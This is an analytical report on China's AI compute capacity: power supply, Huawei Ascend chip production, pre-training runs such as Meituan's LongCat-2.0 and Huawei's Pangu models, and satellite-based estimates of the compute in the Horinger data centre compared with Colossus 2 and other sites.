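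China can supply that power much more easily than the United States. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026). Power lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build, and the waiting time for important grid components has doubled in three years. To avoid such delays, Chinese grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

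SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese developers routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centres in less than 12 months, partly by assembling them from prefabricated modules, which Tencent has used for more than a decade. A data centre of that size holds about 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, worth $1 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price. If equipment has to pay for itself in three years, as Alibaba expects, a six-month wait for a building would waste about a sixth of the chips' value, or $170 million.

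But developers are on course to build data centres much faster than Huawei can fill them, even though some of the space will go to ordinary servers and to chips from Nvidia, T-Head and Cambricon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At two kilowatts each, they would need about 3 GW, an eighth of the data-centre capacity China already has. The 20 GW of projects with delivery dates could hold ten million such chips, more than six years of production at the 2026 rate. ByteDance's plan for Ulanqab alone would need 2.5 to 3 million chips by early 2028.

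## Which models have been trained on domestic chips

Huawei and Meituan have each published details of a large language model that they pre-trained entirely on domestic chips. Several other companies say they have done the same but give less evidence. Many announcements about "domestic chips" are about stages after pre-training.

Of the work done on domestic chips, only pre-training creates a model from scratch. Post-training and inference start from an existing model, which may have been trained on Nvidia chips. One developer quoted in xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* compared the earlier Chinese achievements to decorating a house built elsewhere.

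A chipmaker that says its hardware "supports" a model normally means only that the model runs on that hardware. When Meituan released LongCat-2.0 for free use in July 2026, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all announced support at once, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). Those announcements don't show that any of the three supplied the chips used to train the model.

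### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan unveiled LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for an average token. The number ranges from 33 to 56 billion because the model can send easy tokens to "experts" that do no calculation. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives more than 35 trillion tokens of training text and describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports the launch statement's figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators.

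These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the work involved:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. The model multiplies and adds once to make its prediction, which is two operations, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. For LongCat-2.0:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

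The formula leaves out some operations, including those that compare tokens in a long text, so the true figure is somewhat higher. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the run would have needed 33 times as many operations.

Cunningham estimates that this took about 1.7 million chip-days, one chip-day being one chip running for 24 hours. The estimate assumes chips like Huawei's Ascend 910B and an MFU of 30%, and allows for a cluster that makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time. With a peak speed of 380 trillion operations per second and progress 60% of the time, the calculation is:

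1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (380 trillion × 0.30 × 0.60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

Spread over 50,000 chips, that is 34 days. The run would have taken 27 days at 75% and 51 days at 40%, the two ends of the range.

Meituan's own figures give nearly the same training time. The company said the cluster steadily processed more than a trillion tokens a day (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog, *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), gives the duration as "more than a month". The model card's "millions of accelerator-hours" must be loose wording, since 50,000 chips running for 35 days come to 42 million hours.

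The daily rate also indicates how efficiently the chips worked. Processing a trillion tokens a day requires 3.3 exaflops of useful computation, or about 67 trillion operations per second from each of 50,000 chips. That is 18% of a 910B's peak, which is what an MFU of 30% would yield if training progressed 60% of the time. But a "steady" rate probably describes a normal day without long stoppages, in which case the MFU itself was closer to 18%. xyzlabs relays a Chinese article's claim that the MFU was more than 30%. At that efficiency, 50,000 chips would process about 1.7 trillion tokens on a good day, and Meituan would have had little reason to advertise only "more than a trillion". Alternatively, fewer than 50,000 chips may have worked on the run at any one time.

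Meituan has not published the MFU, the failure rate or the time lost to restarts. It says it raised MFU 1.5-fold and cut average daily failures by more than 70%, but gives no starting figure for either. MFU could have risen from 12% to 18%, for example, or from 20% to 30%. The company also says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model because training had gone wrong. No outsider has confirmed this.

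### Which chips did Meituan use?

Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. The best clue that Huawei made it is that Meituan's engineers improved error handling in HCCL, the library Huawei's chips use to communicate, which they would have had no reason to do on another company's hardware.

Meituan said that each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham therefore rules out Huawei's 910C (128 GB) and 950 series (112 to 144 GB), and infers that Meituan used the 910B (64 GB) or something similar.

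Others have guessed that Meituan used the 910C, which is also possible. A 910C contains two 910B dies with 64 GB each, and software can treat each die as a separate accelerator. Meituan grouped its machines into supernodes of up to 48, the same as the number of servers in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs. If Meituan counted dies, its "50,000 accelerators" could be 25,000 910Cs. These would have the same computing power as 50,000 910Bs, so the estimate of 34 days would not change. If Meituan had used 50,000 complete 910Cs, they would have worked at only 9% of their peak, which seems too low for a run that the company presents as a success.

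### How Meituan fitted the model to its chips

*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meituan's engineers, describes a change to the model that the hardware made necessary. The engineers started from DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small scoring step, the indexer, picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new token. Those tokens are scattered through memory, so the chip has to collect them one at a time.

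One core of Meituan's chips can have about 50 blocks of data on the way from memory at once, each of 512 bytes. The record of a single token takes up 1,152 bytes, which occupy three blocks:

- Three of 50 blocks are in use, or 6%.
- Only 1,152 of the 1,536 bytes in those blocks are useful, or 75%.
- The chip therefore achieves 6% × 75%, or about 4.5% of its peak memory bandwidth.

Meituan solved this by reserving part of the 2,048-token budget for the beginning of the text and the most recent part. The tokens in each part sit together in memory, so the chip can read them in long, efficient runs, and models tend to attend to them anyway.

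A second change reduces the indexer's work. With a million tokens, each layer took 1.03 milliseconds to handle four requests at once, and the indexer accounted for 0.93 of that. Zan and colleagues let two neighbouring layers share one selection of tokens, which would cut the average time per layer to about 0.57 milliseconds. Simply reusing the selection made the model worse, so they trained the indexer to choose tokens that both layers need. In tests on models with 69 billion and 560 billion parameters, the new design performed as well as full attention.

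Meituan has been adapting its software to domestic chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. A company that starts porting its training code today is unlikely to catch up within a few months. Meituan's previous large model had 27 billion active parameters and was trained on about 20 trillion tokens (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025), so training LongCat-2.0 took roughly three times as many operations.

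### How good is the result?

LongCat-2.0 is a useful model, but not among the best. Cunningham reports that outside benchmarks place it near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Meituan reports better results from its own tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it says LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6.

Before the launch, Meituan offered the model anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. The model became one of the three most used there. Its popularity shows that it worked well enough for people to keep using it for real programming, but is weak evidence that developers preferred it to paid models, because the preview was free.

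*The Harder Half*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter issue on the launch, raises a fair objection to the larger claims about LongCat-2.0: the run may have been so expensive that nobody would have chosen domestic chips if Nvidia's H100s had been for sale. Meituan has not published the cost, but an MFU between 18% and 30% on chips with less than half the H100's peak speed suggests a high one. For a company that cannot buy H100s, though, the relevant comparison is with renting chips abroad, which has also required an American licence at this scale since November 2026.

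### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei had done a similar amount of training more than a year earlier. Its researchers described two models within about a month of each other, and the models' similar names have caused some confusion over how efficient Ascend chips are in training. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) covers a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a mixture of experts. The often-quoted MFU of 30% is for the mixture-of-experts model.

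| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| Total parameters | 135 billion | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Ascend chips | 8,192 | About 6,000 | More than 50,000 (maker inferred) |
| MFU | Over 50% | 30% | Not published; roughly 18–30% |

Pangu Ultra was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than LongCat-2.0's. At 52% of the 910B's peak speed, 8,192 chips would need about 76 days without interruptions, or 620,000 chip-days. LongCat-2.0 took almost three times as many chip-days by the estimate above. Meituan's run was therefore new in its number of chips, the size of its model and the fact that a customer carried it out, but Ascend chips had already been used to train a model with that much computation.

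Much of Pangu Ultra's efficiency came from reducing the time chips spent waiting. Huawei split the model by layers among eight groups of chips and passed 16 pieces of text through them in each step. Each group was idle for 7 of every 23 turns, or 30% of the time. The engineers then gave each group six smaller, separate sets of layers, so it had 96 short turns of work for every 7 idle ones, and idle time fell to 6.8%. This change and better load balancing brought the MFU to 43%. Merging calculations with the communication around them and making other changes to the operators raised it to 52%.

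The mixture-of-experts model was harder to train efficiently because its tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Huawei raised the model's MFU, the share of the chips' peak computing power used for training, from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000. The number of tokens each chip processed per second rose from about 150 to about 240. Huawei sent data between servers and within them in separate stages, so that less of it crossed the slower links between servers, and had the chips calculate while data was moving. It also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to balance the load.

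Huawei designed this model to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 possible designs and picked one with 61 layers, which trained almost 15% faster in the simulation than an otherwise identical design with 66. A training step took 15.5 seconds in the simulation and 17.2 seconds on the real cluster.

Huawei took all of these measurements on its own chips, with engineers who could ask the chips' designers for help. The results show what Ascend hardware can do with expert tuning, so an outside lab with its own model design should expect lower performance at first.

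### Runs by other companies

Most other claims of pre-training on domestic chips come with fewer details:

- China Telecom said in September 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on domestic chips, almost two years before LongCat-2.0. It released a smaller model with 115 billion parameters. Meituan's claim to be first is limited to clusters of 50,000 domestic chips.
- iFlytek said in January 2025 that it had trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on domestic computing power.
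- ByteDance says it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips of an unnamed make.
- Alibaba said in March 2026 that it used T-Head's chips on a large scale to train Qwen as well as to run it, according to AI钦天监. It did not say which stages of training it meant.

Other companies have started from an existing model or used a mixture of chips. Baidu's Qianfan-VL builds on language models from Meta and Alibaba. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend chips. Part of the model came from an earlier Zhipu language model. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had cut training costs by about 20% with chips from Alibaba and Huawei. Ant was also using Nvidia and AMD chips at the time, so its models are not clear examples of training on domestic chips.

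*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend supernode. This method can change every parameter of the model, which is more demanding than the common shortcut of training a small add-on because the chips have to store corrections for the whole model. But DeepSeek had already pre-trained the models.

Code can also move in the other direction. *Long-VITA* (2025), a small model for long videos and texts, started with training software written for Ascend chips, which its developers later transferred to GPUs.

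### DeepSeek and the Ascend chips

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends in 2025 is the best-known evidence against using domestic chips for pre-training. Huawei had by then published its results for both Pangu models, so the chips could evidently train a large model. DeepSeek's difficulties probably came from the software and a design it had developed for Nvidia hardware.

The evidence about DeepSeek's V4 is less clear. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei promised that the Ascend 950 would support V4. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done part of the training on Ascend chips, but none of these statements identifies which stage of training.

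DeepSeek is very unlikely to have pre-trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950, because the chips arrived too late. Customers did not receive samples of the 950PR until January 2026, and the 950DT, which is better for training, came much later. V4-Pro, the larger model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, making it about the size of LongCat-2.0. DeepSeek could hardly have gathered enough new chips, pre-trained a model of that size and finished post-training in less than four months. It could have used older 910Cs, but these do not support the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses for training, so it would have had to change its method. Most likely, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and did some of the post-training on Ascends.

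Ascend chips are well suited to much of that later work, because reinforcement learning is mostly generating answers. Many separate copies of the model can do this at once, so a fault in one machine does not stop the rest.

According to a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in July 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek's allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused its next round of fundraising and that the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests that the transcript is at least broadly genuine.

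Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4-Pro. V4-Flash handles about 70% of DeepSeek's traffic from AI agents. If 70% of all tokens went to V4-Flash and the rest to V4-Pro, the chips could process 6 to 10 trillion a day. DeepSeek's paying customers use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips could meet most or all of that demand. The demand estimate excludes the free chatbot. Any chips that DeepSeek used for post-training would also be unavailable to customers.

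By December 2026, DeepSeek had said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. It did not say what share of its traffic they carried.

### Does one Nvidia chip equal four Ascends?

Liang's ratio is about right for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for large-scale training. The table gives the number of Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia Blackwell chip, based on Cunningham's estimates. Most of the estimates compare the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, a system built around Nvidia's B300 chip.

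| Measure | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 | Rated specifications |
| Arithmetic, Ascend 910C | 2.9–3.2 | Rated speeds at 16 bits |
| Arithmetic, Ascend 950 series | 4.5–5.1 | Rated speeds in the same number format |
| Inference | 3–5 | Model of Ascends, partly compared with a test of Nvidia's |
| Large-scale training | 8–10 | Model using reported MFU and downtime |

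The estimate for inference partly depends on a public test called InferenceX, in which a rack of 72 GB300 chips processed about 79 billion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 1.1 billion per chip. The realistic range for 16,000 Ascends is 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip, so one Nvidia chip would process as many tokens as 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. But the Nvidia rack had shorter prompts and better-tuned software in the test. With the same conditions for both, Cunningham's model gives a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3.

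This comparison uses a measured speed for Nvidia and a calculated one for Huawei, so a test of both on the same prompts would be more convincing. The ratio should lie between the two-to-one difference in memory and the nearly five-to-one difference in arithmetic, because inference uses both, and four to one is a sensible figure for planning.

Huawei compares better on energy use than on chip count. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, whereas the older 910C uses about three times as much. A company that replaces its 910Cs with 950DTs could therefore serve far more users from the same power supply.

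The gap in useful training between Nvidia's chips and domestic ones depends on how much of their peak speed the chips use, as well as on their rated speed. If a B300 has 4.5 times the rated speed of a 950DT and does nine times as much useful training, Nvidia's clusters must also use twice as large a share of their peak speed. That is plausible compared with LongCat-2.0, which used 18% of peak speed, but much less so compared with Pangu Ultra, which used 52%. The estimate that a B300 does eight to ten times as much useful training therefore applies to large mixture-of-experts models trained on software that is still immature. For a dense model tuned as carefully as Pangu Ultra, the ratio could be closer to five.

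If nine Ascends match one Nvidia chip in pre-training, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would equal about 1,800 Nvidia chips, less than half of Liang's figure. This may be one reason DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

### Training a model the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger and stronger than LongCat-2.0, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot has not published the amount of training text, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same number as for LongCat-2.0, and estimates that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The simple formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. Both figures are a little more than twice LongCat-2.0's total and about a quarter of 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run.

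The estimate for a run of this size depends on how many chips the company can gather:

| Chips | Days for the final run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 (range 33–146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | About 5 |

The 49-day estimate may be optimistic. It assumes that each chip performs about 113 trillion useful operations per second, or 26% of the 16-bit peak that DeepSeek's tuning results imply for the Ascend 950. Training LongCat-2.0 achieved about 18% of the 910B's peak. At that share, 50,000 chips would need 72 days. But the 950DT can also train with 8-bit numbers, which could be faster if the developer can control rounding errors throughout the run.

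A lab also has to test designs and data on smaller models before the final run, and post-train the model afterwards. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the total computation, so the whole programme would occupy 50,000 chips for at least 245 days. Cunningham concludes that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year, and would probably have to design the model around the chips' limitations.

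Huawei can supply enough chips for one or two labs, but not yet for every company that wants them. Epoch AI expects it to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, including those with smuggled memory, and a single training programme would take 16% to 31% of them. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have 160,000, more than enough for one programme, but in September DeepSeek intended to use them for inference.

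## Estimating the compute in one data centre from outside

Outsiders have to estimate how many accelerators Huawei runs at its campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, bases its estimate on satellite images, company documents and estimates of chip sales. It puts the part of the campus in operation at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Each step of the calculation multiplies the result of the one before, so an error at any step carries through to the final estimate.

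### From cooling equipment to electrical power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building full of accelerators needs a lot of large cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a row of backup generators and a nearby substation as two other features that distinguish such a building from a warehouse. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

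Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and one of its buildings has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably holds ordinary servers and excluded it. That left four finished buildings, two in the West and two in the South.

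Epoch AI calculates the capacity of a building like this:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity of one cooling unit depends on its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI worked out these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Dividing a building's total cooling capacity by an overhead factor gives the amount of computing equipment it can support. The factor is a little more than one because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. For example, if a building had ten units that could each remove 6 MW of heat, and the overhead were 1.2, it could support 50 MW of computing equipment. For the four buildings at Horinger, the total came to 286 MW.

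A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

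The two figures differ by less than 1%, but Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases. In others, it compared the model's results with estimates based on different evidence, such as the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. It had partly adjusted the model to fit these cases, so the model may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Horinger, that range would be 204 to 400 MW.

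Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

### Which buildings are running

A finished building can stand empty for months while its owner waits for servers. Satellite images help show whether the building is in use because the cameras often record different colours a fraction of a second apart. A fan that turns during that time appears in a slightly different position in each colour, which leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image.

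Epoch AI's public database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, records such ghosts at three of the four buildings. Building 1 also seemed to have water vapour above some of its cooling towers in March 2026, and cars were parked outside Building 4 in May. Building 2 had shown no signs of operation. A local government announcement indicated that its construction had finished by about 23 September, and Epoch AI allows another three months for installing the servers.

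A turning fan shows that a building is in use, but not how full it is. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the capacity of each building by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. This reduces the capacity estimate from 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW was in the three buildings already running.

| Date | Building added | Total IT power in use | Total computing power |
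|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 (West) | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4 (South) | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 (South) | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 (West) | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 (South) | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

Each of the first three dates is the date of the image in which Epoch AI first judged a building to be running, so the building may have started some weeks earlier.

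### From power to chips

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. On that assumption, Building 1, which was running by June 2025, would contain what Huawei was selling around February of that year, mostly 910Cs with some older 910Bs. The buildings that opened in 2026 would contain only 910Cs.

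For chips that Nvidia did not make, Epoch AI usually converts power into a number of chips as follows:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 allows for the processors, memory and networking that accompany each accelerator, and comes from the specifications of an Nvidia rack. Cottier and Bye estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs at Horinger, an average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a good check on this average because it uses 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, or 1.46 kilowatts each.

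The estimate depends heavily on the choice of power figure. Tom's Hardware gives 350 watts for a complete 910C and, in the same article, 559 kilowatts for the whole machine. Using 350 watts in the formula would give an estimate of 279,000 chips for Horinger. The machine's total is the safer guide because it includes everything the chips need to work.

Cottier and Bye use 0.76 H100e for each 910C, based on Huawei's disclosures:

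105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. To test whether the chip count was plausible, Cottier and Bye compared it with Huawei's sales. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have between 11% and 12% of them. That share is believable for a flagship site of the company that designs the chips. However, the comparison could only rule out a count that was far too high, and half as many chips would also have seemed plausible.

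The conversion overstates the 910C's training speed. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed because most leading labs train with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C does not support that format, so a lab would normally train on it with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed. At 16 bits, Horinger matches about 40,000 H100s training at 8 bits.

By contrast, Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, will be more useful than its H100e figure implies. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the building to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e at 76% occupancy, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 in the older buildings. But the 950DT can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers and reads its memory 25% faster than the 910C.

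### How far off the estimate could be

The table shows how the total for the three running buildings responds to a change in one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Computing power |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 H100e |
| Cooling estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 or 113,000 H100e |
| Racks completely full | 107,000 H100e |
| Racks half full | 53,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DTs in Building 5 instead of 910Cs | 64,000 H100e |

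The occupancy rate is the figure least specific to these buildings because it covers racks across a whole development zone. A new hall for accelerators may fill at a different pace from an older one with ordinary servers. Chips are scarce, so Huawei has reason to use them immediately, but it may also leave some of its own racks empty until it has supplied the customers who paid deposits.

Chip type is most uncertain in Building 5, the newest. Confusing 910Bs with 910Cs would make little difference to the compute estimate, because a 910C consists of two 910Bs. But Huawei was already making Ascend 950s when Building 5 opened. Few 950s were due before the second half of the year, so 910Cs are still more likely. A shorter assumed delay between sale and use makes newer chips more likely. The assumed delay is four months for Horinger but three in Epoch AI's general method.

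Several errors can also skew the estimate in the same direction. If the cooling estimate were 1.4 times too high and the racks only half full, the total would be about 38,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Cottier and Bye's interval.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Horinger's operating buildings at $6.4 billion, but this figure is less reliable than the power estimate. Epoch's general method assumes $38 billion per gigawatt for every site, whatever chips it contains. At Soochow Securities' estimate of about $24 billion per gigawatt for China, the buildings would cost around $4 billion.

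Other analysts can repeat most of this work because Epoch AI publishes its formulas and spreadsheets. SemiAnalysis also has a satellite-based model but sells it to companies instead of publishing it, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group. The Federation adds that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Someone who wanted to recount the cooling units at Horinger would have to buy the images and learn to recognise the equipment.

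### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated its computing power at 1,112,000 H100e, and Cottier and Bye used that figure when they wrote that Horinger had 7% as much. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%. If Building 2 opens on schedule, the ratio will return to about 7%.

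The evidence for Colossus 2, the American site, is much better than for Horinger. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e each, these 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI checked the filing against the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines. Most of the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from Horinger, whose interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e is 2.4% to 9.6% of the latest figure for Colossus 2.

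Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much computing power for two reasons:

- It has 1,246 MW of IT power, or 7.3 times Horinger's 170 MW.
- It gets about 1,180 H100e from each megawatt, or 2.5 times as many as Horinger.

Huawei could add computing power by building more halls, but only if it had the chips. Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take 3.1 GW and about 1.9 million chips, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold to all its customers by March 2026.

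Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest data centre in August 2024, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later, but over those two years the size of the largest data centre doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027. Horinger is projected to have 141,000 a year later, less than 8% as many.

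Comparing sites does not show how much compute each lab has, because companies can share a site. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so SpaceXAI does not have all of it for its own models.

### Three more Chinese sites

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for other large AI data centres. Of those they examined closely, only the VNET Bayin campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's campus in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has as much power as Horinger, but Epoch AI estimates that its chips are much slower.

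| Site | Computing power | IT power | Chips (estimated) | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | Ascend 910C and some 910B | Huawei |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 108,000 H100e | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | Possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei Wuhu | 151,000 H100e, projected for December 2027 | Not compared here | Ascend 910C in 2025 | Huawei |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 H100e | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | Alibaba |

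VNET, the landlord, has said its Ulanqab campus is intended for large language models, including training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the chips' owner and user but marks both attributions as "speculative". The guess is reasonable, because ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space.

The guess is hard to reconcile with press reports of ByteDance's purchases. A total of 108,000 H100e would take about 142,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI dates them all to December 2025 or earlier. But ByteDance reportedly bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025. If both the estimate and the reports are right, the chips belong to someone else, and ByteDance could at most be renting them. Alternatively, the halls may contain other chips, such as Nvidia H20s that ByteDance bought before Washington froze sales in April 2025. In that case, at the same H100e per megawatt as Zhangbei, 221 MW would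 come to about 42,000 H100e.

Epoch AI also has weaker evidence that VNET Bayin is running. It assumed that servers in each building were in use three months after the structure was complete, rather than dating the start from moving fans or vapour. It does not mention reducing the total for empty racks. If 76% of the racks were in use here too, the site would have 82,000 H100e, almost exactly the same as Horinger.

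The projection for VNET Bayin, 341,000 H100e on 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, is probably too high. It assumes about as much computing power per megawatt as 910Cs provide, but Huawei is running out of the foreign memory those chips need. If the next 479 MW went to 950DTs and provided as much computing power per megawatt as Building 6 at Horinger does, the campus would have about 240,000 H100e.

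There is less evidence about Wuhu. According to a post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that Huawei had so far deployed its CloudMatrix 384 machines at its data centres there. The projection of 151,000 H100e comes from *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026), a Brazilian news article about Epoch AI's study. Horinger should have about 104,000 H100e in December 2027, before Building 6 opens, so Wuhu would be the larger of Huawei's two campuses by then.

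### Zhangbei and chips suited to inference

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site uses Nvidia H20s, which are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory. Globaia's published copy of Epoch AI's dataset lists 213,211 of these chips, a number calculated from a formula rather than counted. At 0.15 H100e each, they add up to about 32,000 H100e, or 40% of Horinger's total.

Zhangbei is the more powerful site by memory bandwidth. Nvidia rates the H20 at 4 terabytes per second and the H100 at 3.35, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's 910C.

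| | Alibaba Zhangbei | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 213,000 | 113,000 |
| H100s with the same arithmetic speed | 32,000 | 81,000 |
| H100s with the same memory bandwidth | 255,000 | 104,000 |

If the chip estimates are right, Zhangbei could read its models' parameters about 2.4 times as fast as Horinger. It would therefore be better at decode, and Horinger at training and prefill. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of compute. For example, Zhangbei would rank far behind Horinger by H100e alone, even though it would be the better site for serving a chatbot.

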